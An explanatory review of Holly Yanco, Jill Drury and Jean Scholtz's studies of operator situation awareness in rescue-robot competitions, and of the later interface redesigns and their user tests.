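# Holly Yanco's studies of situation awareness in operators of search and rescue robots

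## Rescue robot competitions and how their operators were studied

Starting in 2002, Holly Yanco, Jill Drury and Jean Scholtz watched operators drive rescue robots through mock disaster sites that the operators could not see directly. The researchers traced most of the accidents to operators not knowing where the robot was, what surrounded it or what state it was in. The screen sometimes lacked the information operators needed, but they also sometimes did not look at information it displayed.

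Yanco was a roboticist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Drury, at the MITRE Corporation (a non-profit that does research for the US government), came from computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people work together through computers. Scholtz worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, and had written guidelines for evaluating how well people and intelligent systems perform together. In *Applying CSCW and HCI Techniques to Human-Robot Interaction*, Drury, Scholtz and Yanco argued that roboticists had spent a decade improving sensors, mobility and autonomy but had made relatively little progress on the partnership between the robot and its operator.

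### What an operator has to know

Urban search and rescue (USAR) is the work of finding and freeing people trapped in collapsed or damaged buildings. A robot can enter a building too unstable for rescuers, but someone outside usually has to direct it without seeing it directly. Drury, Keyes and Yanco, in *LASSOing HRI*, call such operators "totally dependent" on the robot's interface. If the robot gets stuck, the operator may have to work that out from a camera picture that stays the same while they try to drive forward. As an example of a serious mistake, Keyes, Micire and colleagues, in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Interface Evolution*, describe an operator who drives into an unstable support beam and brings down more of the building.

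The operator needs what is usually called situation awareness (SA). The most widely accepted definition, which Mica Endsley published in 1988, has three levels. Level 1 is "perception of elements in the environment within a volume of time and space"; for example, the operator notices a dark upright shape at the edge of the picture. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean. The operator recognizes the shape as a beam and realizes that the robot's right side is almost touching it. Level 3 is projection of what will happen next. The operator sees that a right turn will knock the beam over.

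Drury, Scholtz and Yanco found this too general to use for analysis. Someone reviewing a tape of a robot hitting a wall wants to know what knowledge was missing and who lacked it. *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Drury, Scholtz and Yanco, 2003) therefore gave a set of definitions for human-robot interaction (HRI). The starting point was a definition Drury had made for software with several simultaneous users, where awareness meant a participant's understanding of another participant's presence, identity and activities. That definition treated all participants alike, but a human has free will and a level of cognitive ability that a robot cannot match, so the human and the robot need to know different things.

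The simplest case has one human and one robot. HRI awareness then consists of the human's understanding of the robot's location, activities, status and surroundings, together with the robot's knowledge of the commands it must follow and the constraints on how it may operate. ("Knowledge", on the robot's side, need mean no more than data available to its software.) The general case, for any number of humans and robots working on a task at the same time, has five parts:

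- Human-robot awareness is the humans' understanding of the robots' locations, identities, activities, status and surroundings, and of how certain that understanding is. Activities include speed, heading and progress on a command; status includes battery charge and the condition of the sensors. An operator who backs into a wall, believing the way clear, lacks awareness of surroundings.
- Human-human awareness is what the people know of one another's locations, identities and activities. Without it two operators may search the same room.
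- Robot-human awareness is the robots' knowledge of human commands and of any limits that people have set, including limits that require a robot to change course or not comply. A robot barred from a weak floor needs that limit in memory when its operator steers towards the floor.
- Robot-robot awareness covers commands from other robots, their plans, and the coordination needed to share out tasks again, for instance when one robot gets stuck and another has to take over its area.
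- Humans' overall mission awareness is the people's understanding of the joint goal and of their progress towards it from moment to moment. An operator so taken up with steering that the victims slip from mind has lost it.

The amount of awareness a task requires depends on how much the robot does by itself. When the system provides too little, the researchers call it an "awareness violation", defined as a case where "HRI awareness information that should be provided is not provided". Taken literally, this definition covers only failures by the system and excludes cases where the operator ignores an accurate reading. In practice, the researchers judged incidents by what the operator had understood, so the term as they used it covers those cases too.

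### The contest

Researchers rarely get to observe a real rescue, and collecting data at one is close to impossible, so competitions were the next best option. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added a rescue event to its annual robot contest in 2000, and RoboCup, an international robotics tournament, also held one. *Rescuing Interfaces* reviews the AAAI contests of 2002, 2003 and 2004. In it, Yanco and Drury wrote that the greatest advantage was that many different interfaces faced the same task under the same conditions. Operators were in no real danger, but they were under some real stress because teams wanted to win and had limited time.

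Both events used the NIST arena or close copies of it. The arena was a standard indoor test course with three sections. The yellow section resembled a lightly damaged office, with fallen blinds and overturned chairs. The orange section added difficult flooring and a second storey with holes in it, reached by a ramp or stairs. The red section was a heap of debris, loose blocks and reinforcing bars around a simulated "pancake" collapse, in which floors have fallen flat onto one another. At the AAAI contests, the whole course covered about 1,800 to 2,600 square feet (170 to 240 square metres), depending on the convention centre.

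The victims were mannequins. Some had heating pads, motors that moved their fingers and arms, or tape recorders that played calls for help; others were only a torso, or an arm sticking out of the rubble. Between rounds the organisers moved the victims and rearranged the walls so that operators couldn't drive from memory. Operators sat at a station with their backs to the course. Each run lasted at most 20 minutes. Teams earned points for finding victims and lost points for bumping into victims or damaging the arena. Because the official scoring formula changed every year, Yanco and Drury compared teams with a simpler one, which was the number of victims found, minus a quarter point for each minor penalty and one point for each major penalty, such as collapsing a pancake layer.

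The robots differed in how they split the driving with their operators. One AAAI team's touch screen offered four autonomy modes, which also describe the other systems. In teleoperation the operator makes every driving decision, and the robot does not use its sensors to intervene. In safe mode the operator still steers, but the robot uses its sensors to stop short of obstacles. In shared mode the operator indicates a direction, and the robot navigates and avoids obstacles. In autonomous mode the robot drives itself.

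Most teams chose teleoperation, and nothing in the rules encouraged them to do otherwise. In 2002 the AAAI organisers offered a bonus for victims found by different robots, hoping that teams would send several out to search at once. Teams brought several robots but mostly drove them one after another, so the organisers dropped the bonus. A penalty for using more than one operator also encouraged teams to have one person drive one robot at a time. The studies therefore contain much more about this way of working than about teams or robots acting on their own.

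### Recording and coding the runs

Before each contest the researchers sent the teams a questionnaire about the robot's hardware, the data it sent back, its autonomy, how mature the design was and whether the interface was custom-made. Participation was voluntary, and one team declined in three years of AAAI contests. During the runs the researchers filmed the operator's screens and, in 2002, the operators too. A camera operator followed the robot through the arena at a short distance. The researchers also drew maps by hand of each robot's approximate path, marked where things went wrong, and collected the judges' score sheets. After each run an observer briefly interviewed the operator, who at RoboCup soon had to clear the station for the next team. An analyst could then use the time-stamped video and the path map to compare what happened to the robot with what the operator could see.

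*Beyond Usability Evaluation* (Yanco, Drury and Scholtz, 2004) reports the first analysis, of the 2002 AAAI contest, in which the team assigned every second of the runs to an activity. They adapted their coding scheme from a method that breaks computer work down into goals and the operations that serve them. Upper-level codes recorded events, and lower-level codes recorded the small actions within them. From these codes, the researchers computed the share of time operators spent on navigation, finding victims, handling failures and logistics such as unloading a small robot from a larger one. Knowing how much of a run an operator spent navigating does not show a designer what to change. Drury and colleagues later wrote that they had found coding very difficult at times, and that the detailed data "did not yield as many insights as hoped".

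The useful material was in the moments when things went wrong. From RoboCup 2003 onwards the researchers concentrated on critical incidents, events in which the robot damages, or could damage, itself, a victim or its surroundings. For each one they recorded the kind of awareness that had failed, if any had, and the task under way:

- local navigation, meaning manoeuvres in tight or difficult places, where a robot might slide down a ramp or bump a wall;
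- global navigation, where an operator unsure of the robot's position might leave the arena or search the same ground twice;
- obstacle encounters, in which something holds the robot up and the operator has to free it;
- victim identification, such as judging whether a victim is conscious;
- vehicle state, when the robot has tipped over or a sensor has broken.

In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (2004), Scholtz, Young and colleagues tried the scheme on twelve runs by the top three teams at RoboCup 2003. Two coders found 52 incidents between them, but only 71% of these appeared on both lists. The first coder missed nine and the second missed six. When they classified the 22 incidents that both had found in eight independently coded runs, they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of .926. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better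 than chance.) The categories were therefore clear enough, but incidents were hard to spot, so a single coder would have counted too few.

Scholtz and colleagues recognised that a critical incident can end well, as when a robot passes through a very narrow gap, but they counted only incidents that ended badly. An operator who was lost but happened to hit nothing does not appear in their figures, so the figures cannot show how often poor awareness leads to an accident.

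Drury and colleagues reported, as their main result, that they could trace all the critical incidents in their first two competitions to awareness violations, specifically of human-robot awareness. They could hardly have found any other kind. Each team had one operator, and the robots neither coordinated with each other nor acted on their own, so three of the five parts of the framework did not apply. The mission was also too simple for anyone to misunderstand, which left only human-robot awareness. Tracing every incident to some awareness violation is a real finding, since a coder could have recorded an incident without one. But "all" may be too strong, because Yanco and Drury write that operators with good SA still occasionally damaged the arena or their robots.

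### Measuring awareness without interrupting

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness (SA) directly, so they need other ways to measure it. Keyes and colleagues divide the available methods into three kinds, following a 1998 paper by Hjelmfelt and Pokrant. In subjective methods, participants rate their own SA. In implicit methods, the experimenter measures performance, such as collisions or time taken, and assumes that it rises and falls with SA. In explicit methods, the experimenter questions participants during short pauses in the task. The best known of these is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

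Self-rating is the easiest way to measure situation awareness but the least trustworthy here, because operators who miss an event are unlikely to know they missed it. The researchers had seen many operators report no collisions even when the robot had hit the arena hard enough to damage it.

Implicit measures avoid that problem, but the scores they use also depend on factors other than the operator's awareness. One AAAI team had small round robots that could turn in place, while another had a larger rectangular robot that collected more penalties. Yanco and Drury suspected that the robots' shape explained part of the difference. Judging awareness by penalties alone could therefore have overstated the first operator's awareness relative to the second's.

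Explicit questions would have helped, but the researchers had agreed to do nothing that might affect a team's chances, so they could not freeze a scored 20-minute run to question the driver. The agreement also ruled out "think-aloud", the standard usability technique in which people say what they are looking at and why they are doing what they do. The researchers had to observe silently and rely on performance, video and a hurried interview. Yanco and Drury accept that this gave them only limited insight into how operators pictured the situation. They had more freedom outside the contests, and in *Where am I?* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) they combined usability testing with implicit and explicit measures. The choice of method is still unsettled in neighbouring fields. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, found no single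 standard way to quantify SA in tests of systems under operational conditions.

The other large limit was that teams entered their own robots, and the engineers who had built them drove them. Drury and colleagues argued that a developer's performance is an upper bound on how well anyone could do with the interface, because a developer knows what every number on the screen means and which sensor tends to fail. If the person who designed a display misreads it, a firefighter who uses it a few times a year probably will too.

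A developer's trouble with a display is evidence of a flaw in it, but a developer's success is little evidence that ordinary users would do well. The choice of runs raised the upper bound on ordinary users' performance further, because Yanco and Drury analysed only teams that reached the finals, and Scholtz and colleagues only the top three. The bound applies to handling the interface and not to searching a building, where a trained rescuer may well know better than an engineer where to look. The researchers could not require teams to use rescue workers as operators, but they once got a fire chief who was attending the competition to try two of the robots.

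## What operators failed to notice, 2002 to 2004

### A camera pointing the wrong way

Four teams reached the finals of AAAI 2002, the first contest the researchers studied. Team B used a joystick and a touch screen to drive a rectangular wheeled robot. Tapping the edge of the video window turned the robot's camera in that direction, and tapping the middle centred it. The team had not finished the window in time for the contest, so the operator tapped a blank rectangle while the video appeared on a separate monitor. Neither screen showed which way the camera was pointing.

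In his first run, the operator turned the camera aside and left it there. The robot was in a tight spot, and in shared mode it drove itself out. Yanco, Drury and Scholtz report in *Beyond Usability Evaluation* that about eight and a half minutes of confusion followed. The operator mistook the side view for the view ahead, so the path could be blocked even when the picture looked clear. Because he hadn't steered the robot out himself, he also had no memory of the turns to help him correct the mistake.

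The operator's confusion about where the camera pointed took up more than two-fifths of a 20-minute run. Team B covered about 325 square feet (30 square metres) in that run, the least of its three runs, though it still found three victims. The operator had turned the camera himself, so he must once have known its direction, but the interface had nothing to remind him. The team added indicators of the camera's direction and zoom the following year.

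In its third run, Team B covered more ground but found nobody. The judges recorded one minor penalty and three major ones, but the operator said afterwards that he hadn't hit anything. Yanco and Drury write that operators often received too little information to realise that an incident had happened. They also saw more bumps to the rear of robots without a rear-facing camera.

Team A's view was limited in a similar way. The team carried four AIBOs, Sony's dog-shaped robots, on a rack behind a larger robot, and its operator unloaded them to search separately. The screen for the AIBOs had only video and some driving buttons. When one of them became trapped, the operator had little besides the video with which to notice.

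The fire chief who tried two of the robots drove one of them through a sheet of Plexiglas, which is hard to see on video because it is transparent. The robot's sonar had detected the sheet, but the reading appeared on a different screen from the video. This is the clearest case in the 2002 material of an operator missing something that the interface displayed. He was only one person, and new to the system, so someone with more practice might have checked the other screen. But Yanco and Drury found that the robots' developers also concentrated on the video, and concluded that operators would seldom check information on another monitor.

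### Whether maps helped

One of the first recommendations from the contests was to give operators a map of where the robot had been. Drury and colleagues recommended this because they observed that operators with maps "were more successful in navigating the arena". The 2002 results are a poor test of this, because the official score was the number of victims minus penalties, multiplied by the accuracy of the team's map. A team with a good map would have outscored a team without one even if both had driven equally well.

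The simpler score that Yanco and Drury used later leaves out the multiplier. By that score, Team C earned 6.25 points over the first and third runs combined, Team D 5.75, Team A 3.5 and Team B −1.5. Teams A and C had maps made by their robots. Team B's mapping software wasn't ready, and it came last, which fits the recommendation. However, Team B also had its video on a separate monitor and no indicator for the camera, and either could explain much of its penalties.

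Team D had no robot-made map, only a plan of the arena entered in advance, on which the operator marked victims. If the second runs are included, Team D leads Team C by 8.5 points to 5.5. Judges penalised Team D for looking at the arena before one of its runs, in which it covered 80% of the yellow section. Its success may therefore show that knowing the layout helps, but it can't show that a map drawn by a robot during the search is a good way to learn it.

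The area covered is not evidence in favour of maps either. Team B averaged 480 square feet per run without a map, while Team C averaged 412 with one. Area is an imperfect measure of navigation, since a lost operator can still cover plenty of ground, but the 2002 contest gives only weak support for the recommendation.

### Stuck robots at RoboCup 2003

In the RoboCup study, Scholtz and colleagues counted accidents more systematically, analysing four runs by each of the top three teams, all with a single operator and teleoperated robots. They classed 26 incidents as obstacle encounters, 15 as local navigation and 12 as vehicle state. The paper gives the total as 52 rather than 53, a small discrepancy compared with the number of incidents that one coder or the other had missed.

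Many times a robot got stuck or entangled and its operator could not work out what was holding it. Some operators listened for revving motors, a method that would be of little use at a noisy disaster site. In other cases debris lodged in the robot without stopping it. The robot was then wider than its operator thought, and the debris could hit a wall or a victim. Vehicle-state incidents included robots lying on their sides, rearing up on their back wheels or wedged under platforms.

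The three teams gave their operators very different views. One operator wore goggles with a head tracker that let him control one of the robot's three cameras. Two of the cameras were mounted low, at the front and back, and the third was higher and could tilt down to show the front wheels. Another team had a movable camera and a fixed one that showed the robot and a few inches of floor around it from above. The third team had a camera with a 360-degree view, a separate video display and a laptop where the operator marked victims on a background map.

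The goggles team had 15 incidents, the team with the overhead view 12 and the team with the all-round camera 26. The difference was largest in local navigation, where the counts were 4, 1 and 10. Scholtz and colleagues attribute much of the goggles team's success to the operator's habit of looking down at the wheels to judge their distance from an obstacle. They repeatedly saw him get through extremely tight gaps this way. He could also back out of places too narrow to turn in, though he had to select the rear camera by hand each time. The overhead camera gave a similar view of the space beside the robot. The all-round view didn't help in tight spaces, although in an earlier run it was useful once for working out where the robot was in the arena.

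The researchers watched operators use particular camera views to get out of particular difficulties, which is better evidence that the cameras helped than the incident counts are. The counts alone are not enough to show it, because the teams had different robots. The team with the overhead view had only two vehicle-state incidents, against five for each of the others, even though it displayed by far the least information. But its robot was also exceptionally mobile, and operators need less warning about tipping when a robot seldom tips over.

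The coders found no incidents of global navigation or victim identification. The RoboCup arenas were smaller than the standard course, so it was harder to get lost. Scholtz and colleagues did see a few such incidents in earlier runs that they left out of the analysis. The absence is therefore weak evidence about searches of large buildings.

### Accidents with good awareness

Human-robot awareness was the only category to which the RoboCup coders assigned every incident. The category is very broad, since a coder can describe nearly any collision as a failure to understand the robot's surroundings.

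Operators could also cause damage while knowing exactly where the robot was. Yanco and Drury note that many of the commercial robots at AAAI were heavy enough to collapse the pancake layers in the red section if driven onto them. This might count as a failure to project what would happen next, which is part of Endsley's definition of situation awareness, but the operator could also have foreseen the risk and taken it to reach a victim.

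Yanco and Drury's remark about damage by operators with good situation awareness comes from their review of three AAAI contests. It might refer only to 2003 and 2004, in which case it wouldn't contradict the earlier claim about "all" incidents. But both sets of data include AAAI 2002, and neither paper gives the number of exceptions. It seems safer to say that poor awareness caused most of the accidents than all of them.

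### Three years of changing screens

Two AAAI teams changed their interfaces from one year to the next but kept the same robots, which is about as close as the contests came to an experiment. Team C's average score rose from 1.8 in 2002 to 2.2 in 2003 and 3.0 in 2004. In 2002 its graphical interface was so slow that the operator mostly used a substitute with 14 text windows and four small graphic ones. The 2003 version had six graphical windows, three for each of two robots. By 2004 a joystick had replaced the keyboard, and the interface was a single full-screen display modelled on video games, with a large picture, indicators for the camera's direction, a sensor display and a map.

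Team B's score rose from −1.8 in 2002 to 2.2 in 2003. It had moved the video onto the same screen as the sensor readings, added the camera indicators and finished its map. It found more victims, 3.4 per run instead of 2.0, but most of the gain came from a drop in major penalties, from 3.0 per run to 0.4. Minor penalties hardly changed. Team C also improved mainly by hitting things less, and it found slightly fewer victims per run in 2003 than in 2002.

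The new screens could have produced this result by helping operators see what was around the robot. Practice could have too, since these teams came back with another year's experience of the arena and their own machines. Team C also changed more than its screen. It relied less on autonomy after 2002, and in 2004 it sent compressed video for driving at more than five frames a second, which would make steering easier whatever the layout. Team C won in 2004 even though its mapping software crashed repeatedly in the final runs.

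The rules probably made the contest harder for returning teams, so an easier contest is unlikely to explain the higher scores. After 2002 the organisers hid more of the victims, reduced their number as the rounds went on, and asked teams to confirm each find with as many kinds of sensor as possible. But the samples are very small. Team C's five runs in 2003 scored 4.0, 4.0, 0.0, −0.3 and 3.0, a much wider spread than its improvement from any year to the next.

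From the same three contests Yanco and Drury concluded that a single monitor was better than several. They pointed out that every team ranked first or second had used one, except Team D in 2002. The official ranks, however, also depended on things that their own score leaves out, such as map quality and the number of operators. The picture is different on that score. (Team E's 2004 entry is missing because its published row repeats the same figures as major penalties and as final scores, apparently a misprint.)

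| Year | Team | Displays | Average score | Official result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2002 | D | 2 | 2.8 | First |
| 2002 | C | 1 | 1.8 | Second |
| 2002 | A | 2 | 1.8 | Third |
| 2002 | B | 3 | −1.8 | Technical award |
| 2003 | E | 4 | 2.6 | Technical award |
| 2003 | B | 1 | 2.2 | First |
| 2003 | C | 1 | 2.2 | Second |
| 2003 | F | 1 | 0.4 | None |
| 2004 | C | 1 | 3.0 | First |
| 2004 | H | 5 | 1.7 | Third |
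| 2004 | J | 1 | 1.3 | None |
| 2004 | G | 1 | 0.6 | Second |

Teams with several displays had the highest score in two of the three years. Team G, which took second place in 2004 with one monitor, had the lowest score of the four teams listed for that year. Across the table, entries with one display average about 1.6 and entries with more than one average about 1.4. Without Team B's very low score in 2002, the multiple-display average would be 2.2.

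This doesn't mean that extra monitors help operators. Team E had three operators in 2003, so no one person had to watch all four displays. Team D's operator used the second monitor only to mark victims. Team J's robots drove themselves, and its result would have been the same with no display. The number of monitors matters less than whether the operator has to look away from the video for something needed while driving, as the fire chief did.

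Yanco and Drury found no strong correlation between the size of the video picture and performance. Team C did best with its largest picture, which took up 47% of the screen, and Team F did badly with one that took up 3.6%. Yanco and Drury write that Team B also did best in the year it had its largest video window, but Team B's video filled a monitor of its own in 2002 and took up less than a tenth of the shared screen in 2003. Team E's dogs had pictures of about 4% each in 2003, but the team collected no penalties.

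### Evidence from outside the contests

Burke, Murphy and Coovert studied rescue workers at a disaster-response exercise in Miami and found much the same difficulty with awareness as among the competition operators, who were engineers in a hurry to score points. This suggests that the contest was not the only cause. Over five deployments, the robots stood still for 49% of the time. About half of what the operators said concerned the first two levels of SA, perceiving what was there and understanding it. Only 16% of their statements described the state of the environment or related what they saw to what they already knew, which is the information a search is meant to produce.

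The operators had trouble fitting the view from a robot to their expectations of how a search should go. Fatigue contributed, but the researchers thought the lack of a mental model of how a robot "sees" probably did too. The drill shows that trained rescuers also put a great deal of effort into finding out what the robot is looking at. It can't confirm that poor awareness causes collisions, because the researchers measured talk and movement, while Yanco's group counted accidents.

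In the drill, operators with better SA talked more with their teammates about search strategy and the robot's situation, and the researchers concluded that such searches need two operators. *Up from the Rubble*, a later summary of three disaster responses and nine field exercises, reports that two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one. It also identifies building SA, rather than autonomous navigation, as the main bottleneck. The contests discouraged using two operators. At AAAI, Team H had designed its station for two people but dropped one to avoid the penalty for extra operators, and the remaining operator had to get up and walk to another station to change robots. Some of the problems that the contest studies attributed to interfaces may have come from having one operator do the work of two.

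### The guidelines

The researchers published three overlapping lists of advice for designers between 2003 and 2006. The items rest on very unequal evidence:

- Interfaces should indicate which camera is in use and where it points. Team B's first run in 2002 is direct evidence of what can happen otherwise, and Scholtz and colleagues had seen navigation fail for this reason in other competitions.
- Operators need a frame of reference for the robot's position among nearby objects, and a way to inspect its body for damage or debris. The RoboCup operators who could see their wheels or the floor beside the robot did well in tight places, while many of the obstacle encounters involved something the operator couldn't see.
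- The display should switch to the rear camera when the robot backs up. The goggles operator had to do this by hand, and robots without rear cameras had more bumps behind them. None of the teams analysed at RoboCup had an automatic switch, so its benefit was still a guess.
- Readings of pitch, roll and traction would warn of a robot about to slide or tip. The 12 vehicle-state incidents show the need for this, though the team with the fewest had a more mobile robot and no such display.
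- Designers should combine readings from several sensors so that the operator doesn't have to do it mentally. Scholtz and colleagues suggested marking obstacles detected by sonar on the camera picture, which might have stopped the fire chief. They also saw wireless interference degrade the video at RoboCup, another reason not to depend on it alone.
- A map should record where the robot has been. The 2002 scores are weak evidence for this because they rewarded maps directly.
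- One monitor, a large video picture and windows that do not cover one another should save the operator from searching for information. Team C's improvement fits this advice, but the comparison between teams doesn't establish it.
- Where several robots are available, one can look at another. Team H's operator did this to find out how a stuck robot was caught and free it. It is a sensible use of a spare robot, supported by a handful of cases.
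- The interface should help the operator choose an autonomy mode. Drury and colleagues proposed this after the first two contests, in which few robots had much autonomy to choose from.
- Designers should build for the intended user and not for themselves. Yanco and Drury point to teams that gave up keyboard controls, some with ten or more keys to remember, for joysticks. Scholtz and colleagues add that rescue teams are seldom called out, so their members would have to use the controls after long gaps without practice.

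## Redesigned interfaces and their tests, 2004 to 2010

Yanco's group at Lowell started building its own interface while the contests were still going on. In *Improved interfaces for human-robot interaction in urban search and rescue*, Baker, Casey and colleagues (2004) began from the finding that operators rely on the video and ignore everything else on the screen. So they put the other information on and around the video, where operators would already be looking.

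Keyes and colleagues describe four versions of the interface, all for the same robot, a four-wheeled ATRV-JR about 77 cm long and 64 cm wide. The robot had sonar on all sides, a laser rangefinder covering the front half and a camera at each end. Its autonomy modes were much like those of the AAAI touch screen, except that the fully autonomous mode, called escape, only drove the robot towards the most open space.

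### Version 1: the rear camera

In the group's earlier studies, more than 40% of collisions were at the rear of the robot. Version 1 therefore showed the rear camera's picture, mirrored, above the main video, like a car's rear-view mirror. It also had automatic direction reversal: when the operator switched to the rear camera, its picture moved to the large window and the driving commands reversed, so that pushing the joystick forward drove the robot backwards. An operator in a dead end could drive out as if the back of the robot were the front.

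Nineteen people tested three variants, each in a different layout of the arena. They averaged 5.4 collisions with only the front camera, 3.9 with both cameras but one picture at a time, and 3.6 with both pictures on screen. Both improvements over the single camera were statistically significant at the 5% level, but completion times did not differ significantly. Fifteen of the nineteen preferred having both pictures on screen, although this made little difference to collisions compared with switching between them.

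Both two-camera variants also had direction reversal, so the test can't distinguish the effect of direction reversal from that of the second camera. Keyes and colleagues nevertheless recommend each feature separately.

The sides of the robot were still a blind spot. The tyres stuck out about five inches (13 cm) on each side, just beyond the camera's view, and were involved in 71% of all collisions. The experimenter warned users about this, but they still drove as if the robot were no wider than the picture. Coloured bars around the video were meant to show how close obstacles were, with more bars filled in for nearer obstacles. The readings changed so often that the bars seemed to blink, and users began to ignore them. Two users thought the bars above the picture showed what was above the robot.

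Five users tilted the front camera down until they could see the bumper. They averaged 8.0 collisions over their three runs, compared with 14.7 for everyone else. Keyes and colleagues conclude from this that seeing the robot's body improves awareness of its surroundings. This fits what the goggles operator did at RoboCup, but the five users chose the method themselves, and people who think to check the bumper may be more careful drivers anyway.

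### Version 2: coloured boxes

Version 2 replaced the bars with a ring of boxes below the video, drawn in perspective as if the operator were sitting just behind the robot. A box was grey when nothing was near, yellow when an obstacle came within a metre and red within half a metre. When the operator panned the camera, the ring rotated so that a red box lined up with the obstacle in the picture. This rotation also showed which way the camera was pointing.

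With fewer colours, the display no longer blinked, but it gave operators too little information. A robot in a damaged building often has less than half a metre free on either side, and a box was equally red whether the wall was 40 cm away or 4 cm. Keyes and colleagues report that users came to distrust the system because of this uncertainty. Drury and colleagues give much shorter distances for the same display, about a foot for yellow and half a foot for red. A shorter threshold would make the boxes turn red less often, but once a box was red, the operator still couldn't tell a near miss from a comfortable gap.

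The version's more successful feature, "zoom mode", was almost a by-product of new mapping software. It showed the robot as a small rectangle, with a line joining the laser's readings of whatever was in front of the robot. If the line didn't touch the rectangle, the robot wasn't touching anything. Users liked zoom mode, but it replaced the map, so they could see only one at a time.

### Lowell against Idaho

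The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) had developed a rescue interface with Brigham Young University. The interface was at first built mainly around the camera's video, and later around a map. The map was three-dimensional, with blue blocks for walls and obstacles and a red model of the robot in the middle. The video appeared inside the map, on a panel that moved around the model as the camera turned. Operators could put markers on the map, and red triangles showed which directions were blocked.

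Eight people with search and rescue experience used both this interface and Lowell's Version 2 in a NIST arena. Each interface ran on its own laboratory's robot. Participants had 25 minutes to explore about 2,000 square feet (190 square metres) and find victims. They then had five minutes to drive back to a place they had already seen, a task they had not known about beforehand. Five people began with the Lowell system and three with Idaho's, and the researchers varied the starting point so that knowledge of the arena would not carry over.

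Operators bumped the rear of the robot less often with the Lowell system, which had the rear camera. Keyes and colleagues saw the Idaho system's robot slip, after which everything it added to the map was out of place and the operator lost track of the robot's location. They gave the system's dependence on an accurate map as one reason for staying with video.

### Scoring what operators said

Outside the contests, the researchers could ask people to think aloud, and Drury and colleagues devised LASSO (location, activities, surroundings, status and overall mission) to score the remarks. Coders mark each remark as positive, negative or neutral in all five categories and check it against the videos and a hand-drawn map of the run.

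One of their examples is "I know the robot isn't hitting anything, but I'm unable to move." Under the LASSO rules:

- Location is neutral, because the operator doesn't mention a landmark or the robot's place in the arena.
- Activities is positive, because the operator has noticed that the robot isn't moving.
- Surroundings is positive if the recordings confirm that the robot is clear of obstacles, and negative if it is in fact touching one.
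- Status is negative, because the operator doesn't know why the robot won't move. Usually it was in safe mode, which had stopped it close to an obstacle.
- Overall mission is neutral, because the remark has nothing to do with the search or its progress.

Drury and colleagues had first tried to pick the one category that best suited each remark, and found it much easier to score all five. Location and surroundings had also been hard to tell apart until they tied the first to landmarks and the second to avoiding obstacles. Before settling their disagreements, two coders reached a kappa of .68. (The paper also gives .79, apparently the agreement before allowing for chance.)

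They concluded that the map-centric interface gave better awareness of location and status, and the video-centric one better awareness of surroundings and activities. The figures support only a small part of this conclusion. The table gives the percentage of remarks in each category, from 100 remarks with the Idaho system and 92 with Lowell's. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as that observed if the two systems were equal.

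| Awareness | Idaho positive | Idaho negative | Lowell positive | Lowell negative | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Location | 15 | 18 | 14.1 | 14.1 | .7 |
| Activities | 6 | 3 | 15.2 | 1.1 | .02 |
| Surroundings | 12 | 21 | 29.3 | 23.9 | .13 |
| Status | 2 | 6 | 1.1 | 9.8 | .28 |
| Overall mission | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 | .91 |

The map's advantage in location was 15 positive remarks against 13, but the Idaho system also drew more negative remarks about location. Drury and colleagues suggest that this was because people often recognised a place by seeing it again, which was harder with Idaho's video. For status, they report 81.8% more positive comments with the Idaho system, based on two comments against one.

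Only the difference in activities is significant, and it favours the Lowell system. This result is weaker than it looks, because making five comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and a strict correction would require a p-value below .01. However, the researchers used a test that treats the two sets of runs as if they came from different people. A paired test, which they used for the other Lowell studies, might have shown more significant differences.

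The robots' equipment may explain part of the difference. Operators with the Lowell system could tell more easily whether the robot was moving because they could see the arena going past in what the paper calls a "well-lit, dual-camera video stream". The Lowell robot had lights and a second camera, and Idaho's had neither. An Idaho robot with a light might have done just as well. The coloured boxes also seem to have helped, although users distrusted them, because people who saw red around the robot usually understood why safe mode was about to stop it.

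Some complaints about the Idaho system concerned its screen. Blue blocks covered parts of the video, and people craned their necks to see the picture when the panel turned at an angle. They also stopped trusting the blocks after watching the robot drive "through" them. These are faults in one map-centric interface, and a designer could fix at least the first two without giving up the map.

LASSO also depends on operators saying what they know. An operator who is sure of the robot's location may have no reason to mention it, and each run produced only about a dozen remarks. The method is more useful for finding what confuses operators than for ranking two interfaces.

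### The case for putting video in the map

Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) provide much better evidence for the Idaho approach in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*. They began with the Lowell group's recommendations from the contests but drew a different conclusion. In a conventional display, the map may have north at the top while the video faces wherever the camera points, so the operator has to mentally rotate one to match the other. Nielsen and colleagues put everything into a single three-dimensional scene, viewed from above and behind a model of the robot, with the video on a panel in the direction of the camera.

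They called the interface "ecological" after the psychologist James Gibson's theory of perception, in which people directly see what their surroundings allow them to do. An operator should be able to see that a gap is wide enough for the robot without working it out from several readings.

The design addresses the mistake that made Team B lose so much time in 2002. When a robot drives forward with its camera pointing sideways, the picture in a conventional interface slides across the screen. In the three-dimensional scene, the robot still moves forward into the map, and the video appears off to one side.

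Nielsen and colleagues compared this 3-D interface with a 2-D one that showed similar information in separate windows. In the simplest experiment, people drove along a set route while the robot helped to prevent collisions. The 32 people who drove a simulated robot took 212 seconds on average and had 30 collisions with the 3-D interface, compared with 249 seconds and 237 collisions with the 2-D one. Another eight people drove a real robot around cardboard boxes from more than 700 metres away. They took 270 seconds and had 6 collisions with the 3-D interface, compared with 553 seconds and 83 collisions with the 2-D one.

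In the next experiment, 60 visitors to a science museum explored a simulated room. Nine of the 30 people using the 3-D interface failed to finish, usually because they had driven into a wall and couldn't get out, compared with 17 of the 30 using the 2-D one. Those who finished with the 3-D interface were faster and had about a third as many collisions. They also stayed farther from the walls, at 0.85 metres on average compared with 0.74, a measure that reflects near misses as well as collisions.

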